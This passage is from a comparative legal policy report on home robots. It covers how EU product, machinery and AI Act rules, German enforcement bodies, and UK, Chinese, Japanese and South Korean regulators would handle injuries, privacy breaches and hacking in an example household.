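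The Act has stricter procedures for certain important products, including security cameras, smart locks and general-purpose voice assistants for the home. If the maker of one of these does not fully apply recognised standards, an independent body must check the product. A home robot has several of these products' functions, but its category depends on its core function, so containing a voice assistant doesn't by itself put it under the stricter procedures. A robot sold for housework would probably stay in the ordinary category, where the maker can check its own compliance, while one sold to patrol the house at night might fall under the stricter procedures.

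The main duties will not apply to robots sold before December 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them later. An update that changes the robot's purpose or affects its security could count as a substantial modification, but a patch that only fixes security flaws normally would not.

These product rules also fill a gap in the GDPR, which binds those who handle personal data but not manufacturers as such. If a robot kept all its video inside the house, that would be good for privacy, but the maker might not be a controller and the family would be exempt. If an intruder then watched through the cameras, the data protection authority might be able to pursue only the intruder.

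### The guest on camera

In event 4, a remote operator sees a guest through the robot's cameras and records her without her knowledge. In the United States, the FTC has the clearest jurisdiction. It could ask whether the maker had promised to blur faces, what the owner had agreed to, and whether anything stopped operators from making recordings. The CPSC could do nothing because nobody was physically injured. If the guest lived in California, she could also request the recording and demand its deletion if the maker was large enough, and she could sue if the recording captured a private conversation.

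In the EU, she could complain to her national data protection authority, which would pass the case to the lead authority if the maker had one. The maker would have to explain why it needed the recording and why it had not told her. If the operator had secretly kept a copy for himself, he would be responsible for that copy, but the authority could still penalise the maker for failing to prevent it, much as the FTC did with Ring. The family would probably have no obligations to her under the GDPR, even though they were the only people who could easily have warned her.

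### The intruder

In event 6, an outsider takes control of the robot, looks through its cameras and moves its arms. The police would pursue the intruder. In the United States, the FTC or a state attorney general could act against the maker if its security was unreasonable, but a break-in alone does not prove that it was.

CPSC might also have a role, since an outsider who can move a robot's arms can hurt someone. The agency can act before anyone is hurt if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. The maker could reply that a criminal, not the robot, would be the cause, and Feldman's narrow view of the agency's mission gives that argument some support. But the argument seems weak when the robot's own motors would deliver the blow. The FCC's ban would not help the family, because it doesn't apply to a robot they already have.

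In the EU today, the market surveillance authority for radio equipment could order the maker to correct the weakness. For a robot sold after the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, the authority enforcing that law would take over. The data protection authority could also investigate if the intruder had reached video that the maker was responsible for.

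## Which EU product laws cover a home robot, and who enforces them?

Under EU law, a home robot with wifi is both radio equipment and a consumer product, and it may also be machinery. Its maker must comply with every applicable law before adding the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. If two laws address the same risk, the more specific one generally governs that risk, and the other still governs the remaining risks it covers.

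This approach should leave fewer gaps than American law, which removes a product from the CPSC's main act once it counts as a medical device. But it is unclear whether a robot sold for housework is machinery. The answer affects who checks the robot before sale, which AI rules apply and which authority deals with an accident.

### The law that fills the gaps

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe and covers risks that more specific EU laws leave out. It applies to products supplied as part of a service, so it covers rented robots. It also applies to products that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker intended them for someone else. If private buyers could be expected to take Unitree's G1 home, the company would therefore find it harder than in the United States to argue that the robot is not a consumer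 product.

Authorities judging whether a product is safe must consider vulnerable users such as children and older people, the danger from hackers, and any functions that learn or evolve. The preamble also mentions the risk that connected products pose to mental health. A European authority could therefore at least investigate a companion robot that made a lonely person more distressed, whereas CPSC's acting chairman considers such harm outside his agency's mission.

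Makers must keep monitoring their products after sale and correct any problems, as Osborne Clarke explains. In a recall, the maker must normally let consumers choose between at least two of three remedies: a repair, a replacement and a refund. This applies even if another law sets the product's safety requirements.

This regulation doesn't require anyone to approve a robot before the robot goes on sale. Its safety duty is also very general, so it is a poor substitute for detailed rules on falling or crushing.

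### Machinery or household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets more detailed rules. It defines machinery mainly as a set of parts joined "for a specific application", with a drive system and at least one moving part. The law firm SKW Schwarz considers humanoid robots to be generally machinery.

A general-purpose robot still seems to count as machinery, though a maker could object that it has no specific application. Makers advertise particular chores, and a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application is still machinery.

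A better objection is that the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive covers them. The regulation gives washing machines with wifi as an example in its preamble, but does not define a household appliance. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery rules describes appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and treats electric garden tools as machinery. On that basis, a robot vacuum cleaner is an appliance and a robot lawn mower is machinery. A humanoid sold as a housekeeper has much the same purpose as the vacuum cleaner, although it can do far more damage.

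There is still a good argument for treating the humanoid as machinery. According to the preamble, the regulation should address machines that move around, learn and work in unstructured environments, and designers should allow for consumers' lack of experience. It would also be odd to protect trained warehouse staff from a humanoid but not a toddler from the same machine in a kitchen. Authorities will probably prefer this reading, but a company that sold its robot purely for housework would have a serious case against it.

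The current Machinery Directive excludes household appliances only if the Low Voltage Directive covers them. An appliance with wifi falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, so, read strictly, the exclusion does not cover a robot with wifi. From January 2027, the new regulation extends the exclusion to radio equipment, so a household robot with wifi might then be excluded. In September 2025 the Chinese company AiMOGA announced that its humanoid Mornine had European certification under both machinery and radio rules (Francis, 2025, *AiMOGA humanoid robot becomes first to achieve European certification*), but that does not settle how authorities will treat a household robot under the new wording. The Commission's guide to the new regulation might clarify this, but the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) show that officials were still working on it in April.

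If the robot is an appliance, the Radio Equipment Directive is its main safety law. It requires makers to protect people's health and safety, including by meeting the safety objectives of the Low Voltage Directive. One of these is protection against non-electrical dangers that experience has revealed. That works for washing machines, which people have used for decades, but there is almost no experience with humanoids in homes.

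### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Some guides, including Osborne Clarke's, give the original date of 14 January. The European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected that date because the original dates were miscalculated, as the compliance firm IBF Solutions explains. Until 19 January, makers must use the old directive and cannot choose the new regulation instead, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

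Several requirements suit a home robot well. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and their control systems must keep them from dropping what they hold. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, so pressing it must not make a humanoid collapse on a child. The maker can leave the button out if it would not reduce the danger. Machines designed to evolve and act with some autonomy must also, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to people.

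If current technology cannot fully meet one of the regulation's requirements, the maker has to come as close as possible. A company could use this to defend a robot that occasionally falls. However, the regulation requires designers to remove hazards before they rely on protective devices or warnings, so an authority could ask why the robot needed legs instead of wheels.

A self-evolving machine must also not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", a requirement that fits a general-purpose machine poorly. For a warehouse robot, that could mean moving boxes between certain shelves. The maker of a home robot would have to either define the task so broadly that the limit meant little or restrict the robot to chores the maker had tested. The restriction would be safer but would remove much of what customers are paying for.

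### When an independent assessor must be involved

Makers of most machinery can do the conformity assessment themselves. For a short list of products, they must involve an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. The assessor may examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's quality system or check each machine.

The list includes machines with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". In such a robot, the assessor examines only those systems.

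The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A robot that kept learning from its mistakes in the customer's kitchen would clearly qualify. A robot like NEO is harder to classify if its maker trains the model elsewhere and the parameters stay fixed between updates. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A fixed model no longer learns, but nobody programmed its movements, so the exemption may not cover it.

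The lawmakers wanted independent checks because self-evolving systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. Fixed models share these traits, which is a reason to require checks for them too. But any changes to a fixed model come from its maker, so it does not really evolve by itself. The narrower reading, which excludes fixed models, fits the wording better, although it would exempt many of the robots for which an independent check would be most useful.

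The system must also perform a safety function, meaning a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. Detecting a child and stopping is a safety function, but folding a shirt is not. Balancing is less clear because the robot also needs it to walk. But if learned software is the main thing that keeps a 30 kg robot from falling on someone, the maker would struggle to deny that the software protects people.

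| How the robot protects people | Must an independent assessor check it? |
|---|---|
| A model that keeps learning in the home tells it when to stop | Yes |
| A trained model that changes only through updates tells it when to stop | Unclear |
| Conventional software limits its speed and force, while a learned model does the chores | No, unless the learned model also performs a safety function |

A company could avoid the assessor by relying on conventional software to protect people. This may also be good engineering, because a fixed limit on force is much easier to verify than a trained model. But limiting a robot's speed and force will not necessarily keep it upright.

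The maker's risk assessment must cover the software updates that the maker foresees when it sells the robot. A later change requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which means that the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary. A robot maker plans its own updates, so it could argue that none of them qualifies. It would then have to show that its original risk assessment covered them, which is difficult if it did not yet know which skills it would add. Unless an assessor is already involved, nobody outside the company has to review this reasoning before the update goes out. This is a much weaker check than FDA's approval of update plans for medical devices.

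### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, imposes its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" AI. AI in a product is high-risk if one of the laws listed in the act's Annex I covers the product and requires an independent assessment of it, and the AI is either the product itself or one of its safety components.

The AI Act's term "safety component" is broader than the Machinery Regulation's "safety function" because it includes any component whose failure would endanger people. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, since a failure could produce carbon monoxide. A model that moves a robot's arms would easily meet this test. The second condition is harder to meet because, for machinery, it depends on the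 unresolved meaning of "self-evolving".

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of its Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to write them into each product's own law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

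The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, and are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

Until then, a home robot's AI must still comply with other rules. If the robot is machinery, these include the Machinery Regulation's requirements from January 2027. Makers can use recognised AI Act standards to show compliance until the Machinery Regulation has its own. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, while waiting for those standards, makers must assess risks against current technical standards. The General Product Safety Regulation covers remaining risks to consumers, and data protection and cybersecurity laws apply separately.

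Parts of the AI Act also apply already. It bans AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule does not address the opposite problem, where a robot turns out to have a human operator.

The act separately lists sensitive uses that are high-risk in any product. A companion robot designed to recognise emotions could fall under that list, and the duties would then apply from 2 December 2027. Moving machinery to Section B does not change this.

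### Could wifi bring the robot back into Section A?

The Omnibus removed only machinery from Section A, so the Radio Equipment Directive is still listed there. A robot with wifi is therefore still a Section A product, as radio equipment. But its AI would be high-risk by this route only if radio law required an independent assessment of the robot's effect on health and safety.

A home robot does not appear to meet the second condition through the Radio Equipment Directive. Under the directive, makers can always assess for themselves whether a product meets the basic health and safety requirements. They may need an independent assessor for matters such as the use of radio frequencies or the protection of personal data if they have not fully applied recognised standards. But under the Omnibus, a product does not meet the second condition if it needs an assessor "solely due to risks other than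 risks to health and safety".

Narrow exceptions may remain. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported an earlier Commission view that AI for cybersecurity and emergency services in connected devices would be high-risk. The new wording seems to exclude AI that only protects data, but it may still cover a function that calls an ambulance. Such an exception is very unlikely to apply to an ordinary chore robot.

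If a robot is both machinery and radio equipment, and machinery law requires an independent assessor for its learned safety system, it is unclear how much of the AI Act applies. The amended Act applies only in part to high-risk AI in Section B products, such as machinery, but doesn't explain what happens if a product also belongs to Section A, as radio equipment does. Someone could argue that the full duties still apply through Section A. Courts would probably reject this, because so many modern machines have wifi that the argument would undo much of the amendment.

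Whether the robot is an appliance therefore matters more than its wifi:

| From 2027 | If the robot is machinery | If it is a household appliance with wifi |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety law | Machinery Regulation | Radio Equipment Directive |
| Who checks its physical safety before sale | Usually the maker, with an assessor for self-evolving safety systems | The maker |
| High-risk duties for its safety AI | Through Commission acts from August 2028, if an assessor is required | Probably none |

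### Simplification or a gap?

The main argument for moving machinery to Section B is that makers would otherwise be regulated twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French occupational-risk organisation, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Its maker could have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, so even modest duplication could be expensive for them.

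EUROGIP also expects that makers will avoid a second conformity assessment. This may save less work than it seems to, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the normal assessment for Section A products. The larger benefit is that engineers will have one main set of requirements instead of two.

The case against the move is that it makes protection depend on rules that do not exist yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for all Annex I products to August 2028, so machinery is not behind other products for now. The duties will then apply automatically to Section A products, but to machinery only if the Commission has finished its work and neither Parliament nor the Council has objected. Lawmakers chose the Commission's deadline to avoid a legal gap, but provided no fallback if the Commission misses it.

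The new rules may also be narrower, because the Commission has to add "health and safety requirements", whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as equal treatment. It would be a safety problem if a robot were more likely to hit people with dark skin because it was slower to notice them, but it might not be one if the robot only followed them around the house more closely than other guests.

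Moving machinery to Section B seems defensible if the Commission meets its deadline, because a fall is as much a mechanical problem as an AI problem. The exclusion of household appliances looks like the larger gap for home robots, and the Omnibus did not close it.

### Who enforces the rules in Germany?

EU countries have the same product laws, but each chooses its own market surveillance authorities to enforce them. The Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems whose makers also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the Omnibus leaves AI in Annex I products to national authorities. A robot maker would therefore deal mainly with national authorities, even if it had developed all its own AI.

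Germany divides the work further, because its 16 states enforce most product safety law. If the example household lived in Munich, these would be the main product authorities:

| Subject | Authority |
|---|---|
| Machinery and general product safety | The Upper Bavarian trade supervisory office (Gewerbeaufsichtsamt) |
| Radio equipment | The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) |
| The AI Act in general | The Federal Network Agency, under the government's plans |
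| The Cyber Resilience Act, fully from December 2027 | The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), under the government's plans |

The Munich office has an advantage over the American agencies because it also inspects workplaces. It could ask the care agency about the carer's injured back and the maker why the robot turned without checking its surroundings. Another federal body, the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, passes warnings about dangerous products to the EU's alert system but cannot order a recall.

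The procedure for machinery is the same across the EU. An authority that has sufficient reason to believe a machine is dangerous must evaluate it, and can demand the source code if it needs the code to check safety. If the machine breaks the rules, the authority gives the company a deadline to correct it. If the company fails, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the machine. It then informs the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too.

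A company outside the EU cannot avoid these laws by selling directly to customers. It needs a business or representative in the EU that is responsible for certain safety tasks and that the authorities can contact. This contact may be of limited use if it is only a small office with no control over the robot's software.

### The broken arm and the slipping pan

If the robot that breaks the child's arm in event 1 is machinery, the Munich trade supervisory office could investigate. It would apply the old directive to a robot supplied before 20 January 2027 and the new regulation to a later one. Both require machines to be stable. Unlike CPSC, the office would not have to show that the robot was defective. EU countries can order a company to fix or recall a machine that meets all the requirements but still endangers people.

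If the robot is a household appliance, the Federal Network Agency would presumably be responsible, although its expertise is in radio rather than the risk of a machine falling. The trade supervisory office might still act under the General Product Safety Regulation if it concluded that radio law did not cover falls. Each authority would have a plausible reason to leave the case to the other. Compensation would again be a separate matter, under product liability law.

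In event 5, a pan of hot water slips from the robot's hand after an overnight update. The authorities can investigate even though nobody was hurt, because they need only sufficient reason to believe that the robot is dangerous. They can also hold the maker responsible without first deciding whether the update or a worn tendon caused the drop. The Machinery Regulation requires that control systems prevent machines from dropping things, that parts be durable enough for their work, and that instructions identify the parts that wear out.

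The new regulation should also make it easier to find the cause. A machine must record changes to its software, and a log of the safety software versions installed after sale must remain available for five years. A robot with a self-evolving safety system must also keep data on its safety decisions for a year. The maker must give these safety logs to an authority that justifies its request, but the regulation gives the family no right to see them.

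These duties would not apply to a robot supplied before 20 January 2027 or one that counts as a household appliance. In those cases, the authority could still examine the hand for wear and ask the maker what it had changed, but it might have to rely on the maker's answer.

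## How do the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea divide the work?

The UK, China, Japan and South Korea also have separate authorities for products, work, medical devices and personal data, so one home robot can fall under several of them. The countries differ more in whether they treat robots as a separate subject. The UK has no rules specifically for household robots, while China is writing a set for humanoids. Japan has concentrated on care robots, and South Korea on robots that travel outdoors.

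| | UK | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Office for Product Safety and Standards, local trading standards | State Administration for Market Regulation | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, Consumer Affairs Agency | Korean Agency for Technology and Standards |
| Work | Health and Safety Executive | Emergency management and labour ministries | Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare | Ministry of Employment and Labor |
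| Medical devices | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | National Medical Products Administration | Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety |
| Personal data | Information Commissioner | Cyberspace Administration | Personal Information Protection Commission | Personal Information Protection Commission |
| Leads on robots | Nobody | The industry ministry, on standards | The economy ministry, on industrial policy | The industry ministry |

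### The United Kingdom relies on general duties

Trading standards officers, who work for local councils, handle the safety of most household goods in Great Britain. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of the business department, takes on cases that are novel, contentious or nationally significant, which would almost certainly include a humanoid that broke a child's arm. Both apply the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which require consumer products to be safe, and can order a recall if the maker does too little. Britain's machinery rules come from the EU's old directive and exclude some household appliances, so it can be unclear in Britain too whether a housekeeping robot is machinery.

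The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers change these rules without another act of Parliament. They can make regulations to reduce product risks, impose duties on online marketplaces, and accept products that meet EU requirements. The Act doesn't require the findings about injuries, costs and benefits that slow down CPSC, so ministers could require a stability test for walking robots fairly quickly. A House of Lords committee criticised the bill for leaving so much to ministers.

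The government presented the law partly as a way to keep up with AI, but it does not appear to have used it to regulate AI products. Osborne Clarke reported in March that the government had consulted in 2025 on whether to recognise the EU's new machinery requirements or introduce equivalent ones. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) found no sign that UK rules were changing. Northern Ireland is an exception because most EU product law still applies there. From January 2027, a robot that counts as machinery will have to meet the EU's new regulation in Northern Ireland, whatever ministers decide for the rest of the UK.

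British workplace law could reach further into the home than American law. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people they do not employ from risks that their business creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. If a maker's operator in Leeds steered a robot's arm into a child in Bristol, the Health and Safety Executive could investigate the maker, because running the robot is part of its business. In an equivalent American case, OSHA could not act to protect the child. The 1974 Act also imposes duties on those who design and make equipment for people to use at work, even if others use it too. That might include a robot designed for its maker's own staff to pilot, though no court seems to have considered this.

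The Executive would have a much weaker case against an operator in California. The Act also exempts families who employ domestic servants in their own homes. If the robot injures the carer's back (event 2), the Executive could examine the care agency's precautions, but a family that had hired the carer directly would have no duties to her under the main part of the Act.

UK rules on medical devices and privacy remain close to the EU's. The medicines regulator judges a device's purpose mainly by what its maker says about it, and the Information Commissioner enforces a British version of the GDPR. The guest in event 4 would therefore have similar rights in London and Madrid.

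British security rules are less extensive. Makers of connected products must avoid shared default passwords, explain how to report flaws, and say how long they will provide security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can enforce these rules. However, a robot could comply with all of them and still have a flaw that lets the intruder in event 6 move its arms.

The family might also find it harder to get compensation. Osborne Clarke explains that a revised EU directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when proof would be excessively difficult. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The presumption could help a family that can't tell whether an update or a worn tendon made the robot drop a pan, at least if the pan injured someone. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't address software, although the Law Commission,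 which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the Act.

### China writes rules for humanoids

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has made humanoids a separate category. It set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in December 2025, according to 杨 (2026), who interviewed a member of the committee's secretariat. On 28 February 2026, the committee released the country's first standards system for these machines. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop it.

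A standards system is a plan for which standards to write, so it does not regulate a robot by itself. This one has six parts:

- common foundations, such as shared terminology
- the "brain" and computing, including training data and models
- limbs and components
- complete machines
- applications
- safety and ethics

In August the ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the draft defines a humanoid robot as an "intelligent terminal" that runs on AI, resembles a person in shape and abilities, and can do complicated jobs by itself. It also proposes a method for grading what humanoids can do and a common system for identifying each one.

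The early work on standards for particular settings has little to do with homes. In June, *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) reported plans for standards on humanoid robots in electrical substations and appliance factories. In substations, wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points. The plans also included a standard for after-sales service, which could matter more to a family.

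China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, has also approved six national standards for humanoids this year. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) identifies one as GB/T 48317.2, on how robots perceive their surroundings. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies generally don't have to follow. Chinese law does forbid companies to make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory standard.

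### The proposed ethics standard

On 2 December the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. The one that has attracted the most attention concerns ethics. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects of the other eight as electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine.

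Companies have begun selling humanoids as companions. UBTech, one of China's largest humanoid makers, unveiled its lifelike U1 series on 30 June, with two models aimed at households and individuals. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported more than 13,361 pre-orders, at prices from 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), with deliveries due to start in September. UBTech said the robots were for "emotional companionship" and were not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. Within days, two industry groups called for ethical limits on such products.

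周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, set out the main requirements of the ethics standard, several of which would affect the example household:

| What the standard would require | What is still unclear |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot while it is switched on | Whether it must also reveal that a remote operator has taken over |
| The maker limits excessive emotional companionship, does not encourage dependence, and provides a one-touch switch for the emotional mode | How much companionship is too much for an older woman who is often alone |
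| The user actively confirms intimate physical contact | Whether washing or lifting someone counts, and who confirms for a person with dementia |
| Each robot has a unique code that nobody can alter | How investigators would establish who was controlling the robot at the time |
| People give informed consent to data collection, and the robot protects private settings automatically | Whether a guest must consent as well as the owner |

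The identification rule could even mislead people during teleoperation. If a robot announces that it is a machine while an employee watches through its cameras, a guest may reasonably assume that no human can see her. A separate signal for remote control would fix this and should be inexpensive to add, since NEO already changes the colour of its ear lights.

Limits on dependence are harder to get right. A maker that earns money from a lonely customer's attention has a reason to encourage attachment, and the customer may find it hard to resist. But talking to the robot may also be the best part of her day. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the ministry accepts that companionship has benefits, especially for older people. A switch the customer controls seems easier to defend than a fixed limit on how affectionate the robot may be.

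The proposal is at an early stage, although some news reports describe it as a draft standard. The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (工业和信息化部, 2026), invites comments on the plan to write the nine standards. The consultation opened on 3 December and closes on 9 December. If the plan goes ahead, the usual next steps are drafting, another consultation and a technical review, as shown in a notice on 29 other mandatory standards from China's standardisation administration (国家标准委, 2026). The requirements could change a good deal during those steps.

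Robot makers will have considerable influence over these standards. Stan reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. The founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot are also vice-chairs of the ministry's committee, according to 陈 (2026), in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*. As with voluntary standards in the United States, the companies have an interest in rules that their existing models can meet.

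### Who recalls a robot in China?

In China, the industry ministry leads on standards and the market regulator handles recalls, so the regulator would be the main authority if the robot broke the child's arm in Shanghai. *Last year, our country implemented a total of 1081 consumer product recalls* (2026) reports that 970 of the 1,081 recalls in 2025 followed investigations by market regulators. Evidently, makers of household goods in China seldom recall products unprompted, so a family could not count on the robot's maker to do so.

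Regulators often summon a company for talks before ordering it to do anything. *Research on the Collaborative Governance Mechanism of Consumer Product Recall* (李, 朱 and 张, 2026) models these talks as a game in which the company knows more about the defect than the regulator does, and concludes that talks can make the company's estimate of the risk more realistic. Recalls are too small when regulators lack technical ability, and can be too large when the public is angry. Both problems seem likely with humanoids, because they are hard to examine and videos of them falling over are striking.

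The recall centre already has some experience with software faults, mainly in cars. *8月有一天就召回近800万辆车，“都是新技术带来的安全缺陷”* (李, 2026) quotes Xiao Lingyun, an official at the centre, who described defects in connected cars as intangible, digital and hard to reproduce. The centre is building tools to find them in vehicle data. The robot's weakened grip in event 5 would pose the same difficulty, and the planned standard on data recording could give investigators records to examine.

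A legal category for humanoids does not change the roles of China's other authorities or the carer's position under labour law. The medical products regulator would be responsible for a robot sold to lift patients, and the Cyberspace Administration for the guest's recording. Chinese labour law generally excludes domestic workers whom families hire directly, so the carer would again have more protection if she worked for an agency.

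### Japan has a regulator for gaps

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry both promotes the robot industry and regulates the safety of consumer products. It can order a maker to recall a dangerous robot. A ministry that wants an industry to succeed may be slow to restrain it. Japan partly addressed this risk in 2009 by creating the Consumer Affairs Agency, after a series of scandals in which ministries had responded poorly when consumers were harmed. The agency collects and publishes information on accidents.

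The Consumer Affairs Agency also has a power under the Consumer Safety Act that would be useful in several of the example household's events. If no other law provides a remedy, it can make recommendations and issue orders to a business after a serious accident, or an event that could have led to one, involving a product or a service. If a remote operator's carelessness injured someone and the robot itself was sound, the agency could at least ask how the maker ran its service, which CPSC has no obvious power to do. The agency seems to have used this power rarely for physical injuries, and it would first have to establish that no other ministry could act. Even so, the power makes it harder for other ministries to justify ignoring a case.

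Japan's health and labour ministry is responsible for workplace safety, medical devices and long-term care insurance. It would therefore deal with both a carer's back injury and a robot sold for lifting patients, though in different departments. Japan's main workplace safety law excludes domestic workers whom a household employs directly.

Japan's largest contribution to robot safety came from public spending on care. In the late 2000s Japanese companies had prototypes of robots that could help older people, but no accepted way to show that the robots were safe. From 2009 to 2013 a public research funder, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, paid for work on test methods and certification. The project included a test centre in Tsukuba, where engineers examined problems such as instability, collisions and electrical interference. Japanese experts took the results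 to the committee writing ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots. One of the first products certified to the standard was a Panasonic bed, half of which detaches to form a wheelchair.

Machines like that bed have wheels and a narrow purpose, which may partly explain why ISO 13482 contains so little on falls by walking robots. Japan's care policy also focuses on narrow purposes. The economy and health ministries list the tasks for which they want new technology, including lifting people, helping them walk, taking them to the toilet and watching over them. A machine built for one of these tasks is much easier to test than a humanoid that might attempt all of them and do the laundry as well.

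### South Korea's robot rules stop at the front door

South Korea has had a law on robots since 2008. The Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act defines an intelligent robot as a machine that perceives its surroundings, judges the situation and moves by itself. The definition does not depend on the robot's shape, so it can cover a humanoid, a delivery cart and arguably a robot vacuum cleaner. The Act mainly promotes the industry. It also allows the government to publish an ethics charter for developers, makers and users, which is much weaker than the mandatory standard China is planning.

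The Act's most practical safety rules concern pavements. Korean traffic law used to treat delivery robots as vehicles, so they could not use the pavement unless the operator had a special exemption. Since November 2023, robots that pass a safety certification have been allowed on pavements. They can weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h, with lower speed limits for heavier robots. Assessors check emergency stops, remote control and behaviour at crossings, among other things, and operators need insurance.

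No comparable certification appears to cover robots in the home. Instead, the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards, part of the industry ministry, applies ordinary law on electrical goods and consumer products, and can order recalls. A robot might therefore need a certificate to walk to a shop, but not to carry boiling water near a toddler at home.

One reasonable argument for starting outdoors is that pedestrians have not agreed to share the pavement with a robot, whereas a family chooses to bring one home. But children, carers and guests in that home didn't choose the robot either. Homes are also harder to test for, because kitchens vary more than pavements, which have kerbs and crossings in common.

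Korean privacy law draws a similar line between public places and the home. Since 2023 it has required organisations that film in public places with mobile devices, including robots, to signal the filming with a light, a sound or a sign. That rule would not cover a guest filmed in someone's living room, who would have to rely on the general data protection law. In 2025 the Korea Consumer Agency and the national internet security agency tested six robot vacuum cleaners and found that outsiders could access the pictures or cameras of some of them.

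### Is it useful to define a humanoid?

China and the UK are the clearest contrast. Because China names humanoids as a category, it can write rules for what is unusual about them, such as falls and emotional attachment, before many injuries have occurred. Makers know which ministry to ask and which standards to expect. The category also makes robots simpler to identify. In June, Beijing launched a platform that can give each humanoid an identity from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). The identity could help the market regulator find a faulty robot after its first owner has sold it.

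Some home robots may not fit China's draft definition, though, which refers to machines that act autonomously and have a human-like form. A robot that needs a remote operator for most chores is barely autonomous. A wheeled cabinet with two strong arms could scald a child as badly as a humanoid could, but its maker might avoid the humanoid standards by not giving it a head. Officials already seem to use the word "humanoid" loosely. A government form for reporting robot trials, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, lets companies class a humanoid as legged, wheeled or "other", and has a separate heading for robots that merely imitate the human form.

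This looseness may affect the statistics too. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a ministry official who said that China built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the worldwide shipments that Counterpoint counted. Some of those robots may have been waiting in warehouses, but the two counts may also include different machines. A regulator that wanted to know how often humanoids injure people would first need to settle which machines to count.

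The government also can't tell from a robot's category what it is doing in people's homes. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that China's standards system sets technical priorities without requiring regular reports on where robots are in use. Liu is mainly concerned with jobs, but the same limitation applies to household accidents.

In Britain, the duty to sell safe products applies to a robot of any shape, whether a humanoid or a wheeled cabinet, so a maker cannot escape it by changing the design. The drawback is that nobody has to work out in advance what "safe" means for a 30 kg machine that can fall over. A trading standards officer would have to decide that after an accident, and the maker's engineers would probably be the best-informed people involved.

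For physical safety, it would make more sense to classify robots by hazard than by body shape. A rule for household robots that must keep balancing to stay upright would cover NEO with or without a face, and would exclude the wheeled cabinet, which needs different tests. Human likeness matters more for emotional dependence, but a voice alone may be enough to create it. China has also acted against dependence on chatbots, which have no bodies.

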